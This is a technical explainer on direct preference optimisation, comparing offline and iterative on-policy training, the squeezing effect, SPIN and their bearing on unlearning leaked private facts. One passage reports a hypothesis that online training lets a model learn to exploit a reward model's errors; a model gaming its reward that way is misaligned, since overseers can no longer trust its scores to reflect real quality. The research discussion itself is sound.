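Developers can't count on that spillover, because the DPO loss gives no direct signal about answers that never appear in a pair. Kim and colleagues showed that two models can both minimise the loss while differing arbitrarily on answers outside the data. They therefore argue for regenerating the data each round, so that it covers what the model now tends to produce.

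### The squeezing effect

The example also assumed that the remaining answers split the freed probability in proportion. Gradient training favours the answers that are already likely. A language model gives each option a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$ with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. If the options are the four answers, a gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log p_y$ changes the scores as follows:

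$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \quad \text{for } i \neq y$$

Training against a rejected answer gives the most likely alternative the largest boost. The boosts do not shrink when the rejected answer is already rare, but a rare answer has little probability left to lose, so the most likely alternative then takes probability mostly from the other answers.

After the first round above, A is down to 0.06. The next table compares rejecting A again from that point with rejecting B, using one step with $\eta = 1$ in each case.

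| Answer | Before | Stale: reject A again | Fresh: reject B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (leak) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| B (reworded leak) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| C (safe answer) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| D (other text) | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Total leakage | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

Rejecting the stale leak increases total leakage and also lowers the probability of the safe answer. DPO's gradient weight would do little to prevent this, because if C is the chosen answer and $\beta = 0.1$, the first round's changes lower the pair's weight only from 0.50 to 0.42.

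Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a softmax classifier with fixed input features, they proved that pushing down a rejected option always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely other option. They also describe trends that are not strictly guaranteed. Likely options tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, and the effect gets stronger when the distribution is concentrated on a few options or when the rejected option is already improbable.

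One demonstration used a small classifier with 50 options. When all options were about equally likely, pushing down the probability of one spread it evenly over the rest. The next test used a classifier that favoured options 5 to 11. Pushing down option 11, the most likely, moved its probability to other likely options (6, 9 and 10) and left the rest almost unchanged. Pushing down option 42, which had a probability of roughly one in 100,000, made option 11 much more likely and lowered everything else, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was even clearer with 1,000 options, and a typical language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens.

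A DPO pair also pushes the chosen answer up, and this can cancel the squeezing. If both answers are options in the same softmax, the $p_i$ terms in the two pushes are equal and opposite, so only the scores of the chosen and rejected options change. But a language model applies a new softmax at every token. Once the two answers diverge, it predicts their next tokens from different preceding text, so the terms no longer match. Ren and Sutherland leave the exact interaction between the two pushes to future work.

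Ren and Sutherland's experiments with real models fit the theory. They trained several small models (0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters) with offline DPO on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of chosen answers, rejected answers, paraphrases and unrelated text. Almost all of these fell. To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen answer. The sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data, faster than the chosen answers had risen under supervised fine-tuning (from −130 to −90). The most likely continuation is not necessarily a good one, and they suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

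If the trouble comes from rejecting unlikely answers, making those answers likelier beforehand should help. Ren and Sutherland also tested this, by running supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected answers before ordinary DPO. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned on the chosen answers only. After four passes of DPO, its answers won 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. Other answers also lost probability more slowly. The method would be an odd choice for unlearning, because it would first train the model to leak, but the experiment isolates the effect of how likely the rejected answers are.

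Sampling from the current model achieves the same thing without the extra training, because most samples are already likely under that model. The evidence for on-policy training is indirect, though. Ren and Sutherland did not track probabilities during on-policy DPO, because the answers change with every generation. They also warn that the model's growing concentration of probability on its most likely answers could have more serious consequences over several rounds of iterative DPO.

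Later papers refine the explanation. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", which the model already separates well from the chosen answer. DPO's own weighting often doesn't reduce the push on such answers enough. An old leak becomes an easy negative once training has suppressed it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, where pushing an answer down makes the model's errors grow fastest. It proposes an optimiser that penalises this curvature, which could in principle help offline training without new samples.

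Pushing down a rejected answer can still do harm when the answer is freshly sampled. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that draws new answers at every iteration, and still finds a use for a score that identifies harmful tokens before each update. When training pushes down a likely answer, the probability goes mainly to the other likely answers. This is a problem for unlearning a private fact, because those answers may well be rewordings of the same fact. A single round on fresh samples avoids the worst of the squeezing, but it can still move the model from one wording to another.

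### Rejecting every current output

So far, the rejected answer has always been one that contains unwanted content. SPIN and similar methods reject every sample from the current model, whatever it contains. Pan and colleagues proved that, if the chosen answers are fixed and $\beta$ is small, this kind of training is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

The proof depends on a short identity. For answers sampled from the model itself, the average gradient of the log-probability is zero:

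$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Pushing down every answer in proportion to how often it occurs has no effect on average. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives this as a standard property of log-probabilities, and the four answers show why it holds. B starts with a probability of 0.25. In a quarter of samples, B is the rejected answer and its score falls by $0.75\,\eta$. In the other three quarters, another answer is rejected and B's score rises by $0.25\,\eta$. Averaged over all samples, the fall and the rise are both $0.1875\,\eta$, so they cancel. The same happens for A, C and D.

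Now apply this to DPO. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-m)\left(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\right)\right]$$

When the margin $m$ is small, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{m}{4}$. The constant part, $\tfrac{1}{2}$, gives $\beta/2$ times the gradient of supervised fine-tuning for the chosen answers and, by the identity, zero for the rejected answers.

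The part with $m$ is smaller by a factor of about $\beta$, since $m$ is proportional to $\beta$. It produces three kinds of terms:

- The rejected answer's gradient, multiplied by the chosen answer's log-ratio, averages to zero. This uses the assumption that the two answers are independent given the prompt.
- The rejected answer's gradient, multiplied by its own log-ratio, averages to the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model.
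- The terms with the chosen answer's gradient slightly change the weight on supervised fine-tuning.

Leaving out the small change in weight, the result is Theorem 4.5 of Pan and colleagues:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\left(-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the fixed distribution of chosen answers. The first term is the supervised loss and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. On average, the rejected samples contribute only the penalty. Any single sample still pushes in some direction, so sampling also adds noise to the updates.

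Pan and colleagues note that $\beta$ is often between 0.03 and 0.1 in practice, but strictly the approximation requires the margin to be small. At $m = 1$ the true weight is 0.27 and the approximation gives 0.25. At $m = 4$, the margin in the last row of the Wei-Jun Chen table, the true weight is 0.02 and the approximation gives −0.5. The theorem therefore describes training while the margins are small and is of little use for pairs the model has already learned.

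Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning. They used the best available answer to each prompt as the chosen one, and compared DPO on fresh rejected answers ($\beta = 0.1$) with further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone. The table gives results averaged over three runs for UltraFeedback, a set of about 42,000 prompts. AlpacaEval 2 measures a length-adjusted win rate on general instructions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The last row comes from another experiment in the same paper, which used offline DPO with the same chosen answers and the lowest-scoring available answers as the rejected ones.

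| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Supervised, chosen answers only | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, fresh rejected answers | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| Offline DPO, worst answers rejected | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, DPO with fresh rejected answers scored 37.6 and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller set of 4,603 prompts, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. These differences are small compared with the gain over the starting model, as the theorem predicts. But DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons across the two datasets, so the rejected answers may have contributed a little. The two methods used different learning rates, which makes such small differences hard to interpret.

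The offline row is more surprising. Rejecting a fixed set of poor answers did better than rejecting fresh samples on four of the five tests, and the same was true on Open Assistant 2. This fits the theory, because the downward push on answers from other sources does not cancel out. Freshness alone doesn't help much if training rejects good samples along with bad ones.

SPIN's results seem to contradict the theorem, since SPIN raised benchmark scores while further supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset lowered them. A likely part of the explanation is that SPIN samples only once per round. At the first update of a round, the model equals its reference, the margin is zero, and the average gradient is exactly half of $\beta$ times the supervised one. After that, the rejected answers come from the old model $\pi_t$ and the push-down stops cancelling:

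$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = -\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi)$$

Minimising the loss then pushes the model away from its earlier version, which supervised fine-tuning does not do. Rejecting every output therefore has a direct effect only to the extent that the outputs are slightly out of date.

### How much the rejected answers matter

Pan and colleagues conclude more generally that the quality of the chosen answers matters most to how well DPO works. When they kept the best answers as the chosen ones and varied the quality of the rejected ones, the AlpacaEval 2 score on UltraFeedback stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. When they kept the worst answers as the rejected ones and improved the chosen ones, the score rose from 25.8 to 36.5. Changing the quality gap between the two answers while keeping the chosen ones identical made a difference of only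 0.8 to 1.4 points.

In a further experiment, replacing 10% of the offline data with pairs that included samples from the model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were mediocre. Replacing 20% gave no further benefit. Kim and colleagues also improved the chosen answers, over two rounds. In each round, they sampled several answers from the current model and used a reward model to pick the best as the new chosen answer. The final model won 58.6% of comparisons against a model trained on the original pairs.

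Other papers find that the choice of rejected answers matters a lot when the task is hard. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trained a separate model to write coherent solutions that reach wrong conclusions. Using these as the rejected answers improved reasoning across three models and seven benchmarks, while simpler ways of picking wrong answers often made the model worse than it was after reinforcement learning. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that models can learn significantly more from plausible wrong answers than from correct ones, because the correct answers are already fairly likely. A model's own mistakes are plausible in the sense that the model is likely to generate them, so they are natural candidates for rejected answers if there is a way to tell them from good answers.

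These benchmarks measure overall answer quality, so Pan and colleagues' results do not show whether rejected answers matter for removing a particular fact when those answers contain it. But if training rejects all current outputs, Theorem 4.5 implies that the fact disappears mainly because raising the probability of the chosen answer lowers the probability of answers that contain it.

### Rejecting only the leaks

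A filter changes the result. Suppose a detector checks each fresh sample and only the leaking ones become rejected answers. Let $P$ be the probability that the model leaks on prompt $x$, which is the sum of $\pi(y \mid x)$ over all leaking answers. The average gradient over leaking samples is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\middle|\, y \text{ leaks}\right] = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{y \text{ leaks}} \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla P}{P} = \nabla \log P$$

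This is the same calculation as before, but the sum now covers only part of the answers. Over all answers, the contributions from leaks and from clean answers add up to zero. The filter removes the clean answers' contribution, so nothing is left to cancel the leaks'. To leading order in $\beta$, the DPO gradient becomes

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\left(-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right] + \log P\right)$$

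With fresh rejected answers, training raises the probability of the chosen answer and also lowers the total probability of leaking, across every wording the model might use. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same identity for correct answers, whose total probability training aims to raise.

The derivation assumes that the samples are fresh at every update, that $\beta$ is small enough to keep the margins small, and that the chosen and rejected answers are independent given the prompt. The last condition holds when the chosen answer is fixed in advance, but it can fail if developers match chosen answers to rejected ones, for instance by picking the chosen answer that most resembles a given leak. The detector also has to be accurate, because training lowers the probability of any harmless answers it flags.

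In the four-answer example, the filter would reject A in 71% of cases and B in 29%. For a step of size $\eta$, the average change in score is $-0.106\,\eta$ for A, $-0.044\,\eta$ for B, $+0.10\,\eta$ for C and $+0.05\,\eta$ for D. Total leakage falls, although B's probability rises slightly at first because A's score falls much more. The other text, D, gains along with the safe answer, C, because pushing down the rejected answer does not distinguish between clean answers, so the chosen answer has to distinguish between them.

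Training on out-of-date samples from the start of the round still lowers $\log P$, but it can also lower the loss by moving probability from the old leaks to new ones. This is possible because the log-probability of a leak is $\log P$ plus the log of that leak's share of all leakage. In the first round of the example, the log-probability of A fell by 2.30, of which only 0.27 came from less leakage overall and 2.03 came from B replacing A. Resampling more often limits this substitution, because any new leak that becomes common soon appears among the rejected answers.

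Lowering $\log P$ rather than $P$ matters once leaks become rare. Ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards clean answers follows the gradient of $P$, which equals $P\,\nabla \log P$. When the model leaks once in a hundred answers, this is a hundredth of the size of $\nabla \log P$. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found a similar problem when training models to choose a safe fallback if they were unlikely to succeed. They proved that the ordinary gradient vanishes as one outcome approaches certainty, so a model that always falls back gets almost no signal to start solving tasks again. In a maze task, models trained with standard algorithms ended up choosing the fallback every time. An objective built from log-probabilities prevented this by keeping a useful gradient.

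The advantage depends on finding leaks to reject. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows that if training draws $N$ samples per prompt and skips prompts with no relevant sample, the average update is $\nabla \log P$ multiplied by the chance of finding at least one. With 30 samples and a leak rate of one in a thousand, that chance is about 3%, so the average update is about 30 times the ordinary gradient instead of 1,000 times. As leaks get rarer still, the update shrinks in proportion to $P$ unless the number of samples grows.

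Filtering also removes a safeguard. When training rejected every output, the rejected samples supplied a KL penalty on everything the model writes. If only leaks are rejected, the corresponding terms involve only leaks, and nothing in the loss keeps the model's other clean answers close to the reference model. Like the gradient-ascent objective, $\log P$ also has no lower bound, so over-suppression is possible. A loss on the retain set, or some other constraint, has to replace the KL penalty.

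## Measured comparisons with offline training

In theory, resampling the rejected answers should help when something sorts the good samples from the bad, because training can then push down each mistake in its current form. Experiments that compare iterative with offline training ask whether this works in practice, and often which method is more stable. "Stable" can mean three things:

- **Smooth training:** loss, reward and answer length change steadily, without sudden jumps or collapses.
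- **Reliable results:** the final score holds up across random seeds, hyperparameters, tasks and starting models.
- **Retention:** the model keeps the abilities that training did not target.

A run can have one of these properties without the others. Unlearning depends most on reliable results and retention, since a jagged loss curve doesn't matter if the final model is good. None of the experiments below removes information from a model, so they provide only indirect evidence about unlearning.

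The early evidence favoured fresh answers. Tajwar and colleagues (2024) concluded that a model's own answers, even mediocre ones, make better preference data than answers from elsewhere. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss to train on both kinds of data for four tasks, including summarisation and helpful chat. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target. They compared models at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so neither method could score higher just by changing the model more.

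At a given divergence, online training generally gave better answers. The best online model also beat the best offline model on all four tasks, though only narrowly on two. This is evidence that the online advantage is reliable, because Tang and colleagues used a single set of hyperparameters for online training but pooled results from a sweep of settings for offline training. They also found that the offline models were better at telling good answers from bad ones but worse at writing good answers.

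### Varying the resampling interval

Lanchantin and colleagues covered the range from offline to fully online training by varying $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. They started from the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1. Their offline runs also used the starting model's own answers, so the comparison tests the effect of refreshing the answers, not of using another model's answers.

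The training covered two tasks, mathematics and chat. The mathematics task drew on about 261,000 problems with known answers from the NuminaMath dataset. A program checked the model's answers, and each pair consisted of a random correct answer and a random incorrect one. The chat task used 1,000 prompts from real users, and a reward model picked the best and worst answers. The table gives accuracy on three mathematics tests and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

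| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | too unstable | too unstable |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | not run | not run | not run | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
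| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement on Math500 and about a quarter on AlpacaEval 2. How often the answers were refreshed mattered much less. On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after each one, with differences within measurement error. Arena-Hard scores seem to improve with more frequent refreshing, but when an older GPT-4 model judged the answers, the three DPO runs with refreshed answers scored within 1.3 points of one another.

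The chat results are a cleaner test of refreshing the answers than the mathematics results. On mathematics, the DPO runs that refreshed the answers also replaced the reference model, while the offline run kept the original one, so part of the gap could come from the change of reference model. On chat, every run kept the original reference model, and the gap on AlpacaEval 2 was much larger than any of the gaps on mathematics.

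These results suggest that training in rounds works almost as well as fully online training, as long as the rounds are short. TOFU's largest standard forget set has 400 questions. In batches of 64, one pass through it takes about six updates, so resampling after every pass would keep the rounds well within the range that worked.

#### Instabilities during training

Lanchantin and colleagues report that DPO runs often diverged suddenly. They reduced the problem by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so when epsilon is tiny, updates stay large even where the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise. A larger epsilon shrinks these updates but slows learning, which a higher learning rate can offset.

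The chat run with $s = 100$ was too unstable to use, although the same interval worked on mathematics. The chat dataset had only 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates made about three passes over it before the answers were refreshed. The chat runs also used a $\beta$ of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for mathematics, which lets the model move further from its reference. Both differences probably made the answers become outdated faster, so the longest safe interval depends on the dataset and the other settings.

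Answers could become too short in mathematics, and they grew too long in chat. In mathematics, the starting model's shorter answers were more often correct. With a fixed reference model, online DPO could push too far towards short answers, and both answer length and reward collapsed. Replacing the reference model along with the sampling model prevented the collapse, even though the original model then no longer constrains training. In chat, answers grew longer because the reward model favoured length. To counter this, the final checkpoint was chosen by a length-adjusted reward.

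Entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, also fell sharply in every mathematics run with refreshed answers. It did not fall in the offline run, but that measurement used answers from the old model, so it could have missed a decline. Adding a loss term that rewards entropy did not reliably solve the problem. The likelihood term, which had helped Pang and colleagues so much, brought no benefit, apparently because the chosen answers were not losing much probability without it.

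#### Effects on other abilities

The same experiments show that training on one kind of prompt can damage retention. After online DPO on chat prompts alone, the score on Math500 fell from 47.4 to 35.0, and on AMC23 from 23.7 to 15.0. When Lanchantin and colleagues mixed both kinds of prompts in every batch, the model reached 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to or above the scores from training on each kind separately. They ran no offline version of this test, so the results don't show whether resampling makes forgetting worse. They do support using a retain set in unlearning, where the training prompts are much narrower.

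### Several rounds compared with reinforcement learning

Iterative DPO can also be compared with reinforcement learning, which usually takes more compute. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on 8,000 of the harder problems in the MATH dataset. In each of six rounds, the model answered the problems and a program sorted the answers into correct and incorrect to make pairs. Progress had almost stopped after three rounds at a temperature of 0.7. Raising the temperature to 1.0 and then to 1.2 gave more varied answers and some further improvement.

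The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 32.0 to 48.2. Other groups had trained four models from the same base using reinforcement learning without extra supervised data, and those models' averages ranged from 43.7 to 48.7. A rival iterative DPO model, trained on about 200,000 problems, averaged 47.0.

The exact order of these models means little, because AMC23 has only 40 problems and three more correct answers there raise the five-test average by 1.5 points. Much of the average for the model from Tu and colleagues comes from that test, where it scored 67.5 and no reinforcement learning model scored above 60. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, it scored 74.8, below all four reinforcement learning models. It is safer to conclude that six rounds of DPO performed about as well as reinforcement learning on these tests.

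The difference in compute is clearer. The whole process took about a day on four A800 GPUs, or two to three days on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. One of the reinforcement learning models had needed 32 H100 GPUs for a day and a half, and another eight A100s for a day. Each round of the DPO runs took 2 to 2.5 hours of sampling and one hour of training on the four GPUs.

The models also seemed to retain their other abilities. On five tests outside the training data, including Chinese mathematics, programming and reading comprehension, the average rose from 46.0 to 51.4. The largest drop was 0.4 points, in reading comprehension. Answer length stayed fairly steady while accuracy rose, so these runs avoided the collapse that Lanchantin and colleagues saw.

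The benefit depended on the starting model. In a separate experiment with one round of DPO, the best version raised the average score on four mathematics tests from 56.7 to 64.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 25.4 to 26.5 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. With a reward model that Tu and colleagues retrained in every round, the Qwen model's average rose from 62.7 after the first round to 65.8 after the third. The reward model and the training answers both improved between rounds, so the gain can't be attributed to resampling alone.

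### Evidence in favour of offline training

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) report the clearest contrary result in *CROCO*, where they trained models in several European languages. In the offline recipe, the model wrote 64 answers to each prompt before training, and a separate reward model scored them. The chosen answer was the one with the highest score. The rejected answer was the one with the score closest to two standard deviations below the average, which made it clearly worse but not the worst available.

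For the comparison with online DPO, EuroLLM-9B was trained with each method and tested on seven Danish tasks. Offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 points by step 200 and held that gain. With online DPO, the average stayed within 0.2 points of the untrained model's and fluctuated much more.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott blame a feedback loop. In online training, the language model keeps adjusting to the reward model's scores, so it can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. In offline training, the reward model labels the data once, and the language model can't tailor new answers to its scores. If this explanation is right, the reward should have kept rising during the online run while the Danish scores stayed flat.

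Another possible explanation is that the online run drew only 16 answers per prompt to save computation. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 64 answers averages about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 only about 1.8. If the online run also used its best answer as the chosen one, it was learning from weaker examples, and Pan and colleagues had found that the quality of the chosen answers matters most.

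The effect is also small. In the paper's main results, offline training on Danish data gained 1.0 points rather than 0.6, a difference nearly as large as the gap between the two methods. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott call the comparison suggestive because it covers one language and one online method with fewer samples.

The study's evidence on retention is stronger. Supervised fine-tuning on translated data lowered the two models' average score for a language by up to 11.3 points, while DPO on self-generated pairs never lowered it by more than 1.3. So offline training on a model's own answers can largely preserve its other abilities, at least when the pairs cover many tasks. Training EuroLLM-9B on another model's answers instead usually produced smaller gains, though not on Danish. Much of the benefit of on-policy data may therefore come from the first set of samples, before any new ones are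 generated.

#### A noisier path to similar results

Online training can also be less smooth than offline training without ending up worse. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a model against each other. One copy, the proposer, writes mathematics questions with answers, and the other, the solver, tries to solve them. In the online version, both copies learn at every step. In their "offline" version, the proposer trains for ten steps while the solver is frozen, and then the solver trains for five steps on the saved questions while the proposer is frozen.

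For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the online version varied more over training than the offline version on five of six measures of reward, spread of reward and loss. The solver's average reward, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.17 online and 0.11 offline. The final scores were still similar. Across six models of different sizes, the online version had the higher average on four and the offline version on two, with differences of 0.4 to 2.2 points.

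Both versions used GRPO with newly sampled solutions, so this is closer to a comparison between fully online training and training in rounds, and it doesn't test fixed preference pairs. Freezing one side for a few steps made the solver's curves smoother with little loss in the final result, which fits what Lanchantin and colleagues found about longer resampling intervals.

### A case where offline training failed

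Training on fixed pairs can cause problems when an output must follow a strict format. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained small models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two numbers that set an equaliser. About 90,000 listener reactions determined which settings counted as good. The table shows the percentage of outputs in a valid format when requests were unlike those in training.

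| $\beta$ | DPO, 0.5B model | DPO, 1.5B model | GRPO, 0.5B model | GRPO, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 47 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 81 | 69 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 98 | 10 | 94 | 100 |

Stylianou and colleagues explain that DPO only compares the two answers in a pair, so malformed outputs outside the pairs can become more likely unnoticed. In GRPO, any malformed output that the model samples gets the lowest possible reward, so training corrects new errors as they appear. In iterative unlearning, a leak detector could similarly identify new leaks in the model's samples so that training corrects them.

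Weak regularisation does not fully explain the format failures, because the larger model also did badly at $\beta = 1.0$, the strongest setting. At $\beta = 0$, the standard DPO gradient is zero, so DPO should leave the model unchanged. The zeros in the first row therefore probably describe the untrained models with the short prompt used in training. With a detailed prompt, the untrained 1.5B model always produced valid output. In some of the other runs, DPO may have failed to teach the format rather than broken it.

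The comparison changes both the loss and the source of the answers, since the online method is GRPO and not online DPO. It therefore shows that sampling with a format check is reliable here, but not how much of the benefit comes from sampling alone. Adding DPO after GRPO, with new pairs drawn largely from the GRPO model, gave the 1.5B model its best result when the GRPO stage used 16 samples per prompt. The model's score for matching listeners' preferences rose from 0.52 to 0.60, and every output was still valid. With 2, 8 or 32 samples, adding DPO lowered the score, in one case from 0.50 to 0.27. With 4, it raised the score from 0.51 to 0.56, but only 78% of the outputs were valid.

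### What decides which method wins

The starting model matters because its own answers have to be good enough to learn from. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) trained three models for two rounds, using every combination of their own answers and outside answers across the rounds. Llama 3 did better with its own answers in both rounds, while Phi-2, a much smaller model, did better with outside answers. Zephyr benefited from outside answers in the first round and its own in the second. Unlearning with a fixed counterfactual answer uses both sources, since the good answer comes from outside and only the rejected one has to come from the model.

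The judge matters even more in iterative training, because it has to score answers that keep changing. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a weak model to judge a stronger one's answers. This worked well offline, but in online DPO it did substantially worse than a dedicated reward model. The paper suggests that the judge would need continual updating to keep up with the model in training, as Tu and colleagues did by retraining their reward model in each round. In another test, they randomly reversed some preference labels. DPO tolerated a few wrong labels, but accuracy dropped significantly as the errors became more common.

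Differences in how reliably the outputs were scored explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Resampling gave clear gains on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and on chat with a strong reward model. It did not help on the Danish tasks, where a reward model trained on English preferences scored the answers. A leak detector for known facts may come closer to the reliability of an answer checker, but it has to recognise the rewordings that appear in later rounds, because training will not penalise the ones it misses.

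The last condition is how many answers developers can generate and score. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO on a model for protein structures, with a fixed number of scored samples and five random seeds. With 100 samples, the two methods performed almost equally. With 1,000, online DPO reached a structural similarity score of 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every sample count. This is a different kind of model, but the pattern makes sense for language models too, because a few samples are hardly enough for more than one useful refresh.

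For general training, the extra computation can be a good reason to stay offline. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* found that iterative DPO consistently won more comparisons than offline DPO, but proposed an offline substitute to save computation. Pan and colleagues also point to the cost of calling a judge throughout training.

Unlearning usually involves far fewer prompts than the 8,000 problems that Tu and colleagues used. If a forget set has 400 questions and the answers are of similar length, developers could draw 20 times as many samples per question with the same compute. This would help them find leaks that have become rare.

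## How repeated rounds become unstable, and the repairs

Most of the benefit of resampling comes in the first two rounds. Later rounds tend to add less, and some make the model worse. The usual causes are samples that have become almost identical to the chosen answer, errors inherited through the reference model, suppression that goes too far, and answers that grow longer every round. Researchers have proposed repairs for all of these, but they designed most of them to improve general helpfulness, and some would work against unlearning.

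### When samples match the chosen answer

SPIN always labels the dataset's answer as preferred and a fresh sample from the model as rejected. If the two texts are identical, their log-ratios are too, so the margin is zero for any model parameters. The loss stays at $\log 2$, about 0.69, and the pair contributes no gradient. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, argue that this vanishing gap destabilises SPIN, because every possible model minimises a constant loss.

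They trained the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model for five rounds on 50,000 prompts and averaged its scores on ten benchmarks. The starting model scored 38.56.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| T-SPIN without the starting model's answers | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |

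SPIN's average score peaked in the third round. It then fell by only half a point, even though MMLU dropped by 4.2 points and IFEval rose by 8.4.

The repair, T-SPIN, adds a third answer, $y_0$, which comes from the starting model. With $y_l$ as the fresh sample, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}} = -\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}\right) - 0.1\,\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi(y_0 \mid x)}\right)$$

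T-SPIN's first term makes the chosen answer more likely than the fresh sample. The second makes the fresh sample more likely than the old one, which assumes the model has improved since then. If $y_w$ and $y_l$ become identical, the second term still provides a gradient. In round 1, both samples come from the starting model, so training uses only the first term. Like SimPO, T-SPIN has no reference model.

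Removing the comparison with the old answers lowered the final average by 1.7 points. But the version without it did not decline in the later rounds either, even though its loss is also constant when the two texts match. The vanishing gap therefore can't be the only reason for SPIN's decline, and the reference model probably contributed. About two-thirds of T-SPIN's rise between the first and last rounds comes from IFEval alone, where the score went from 7.0 to 31.1.

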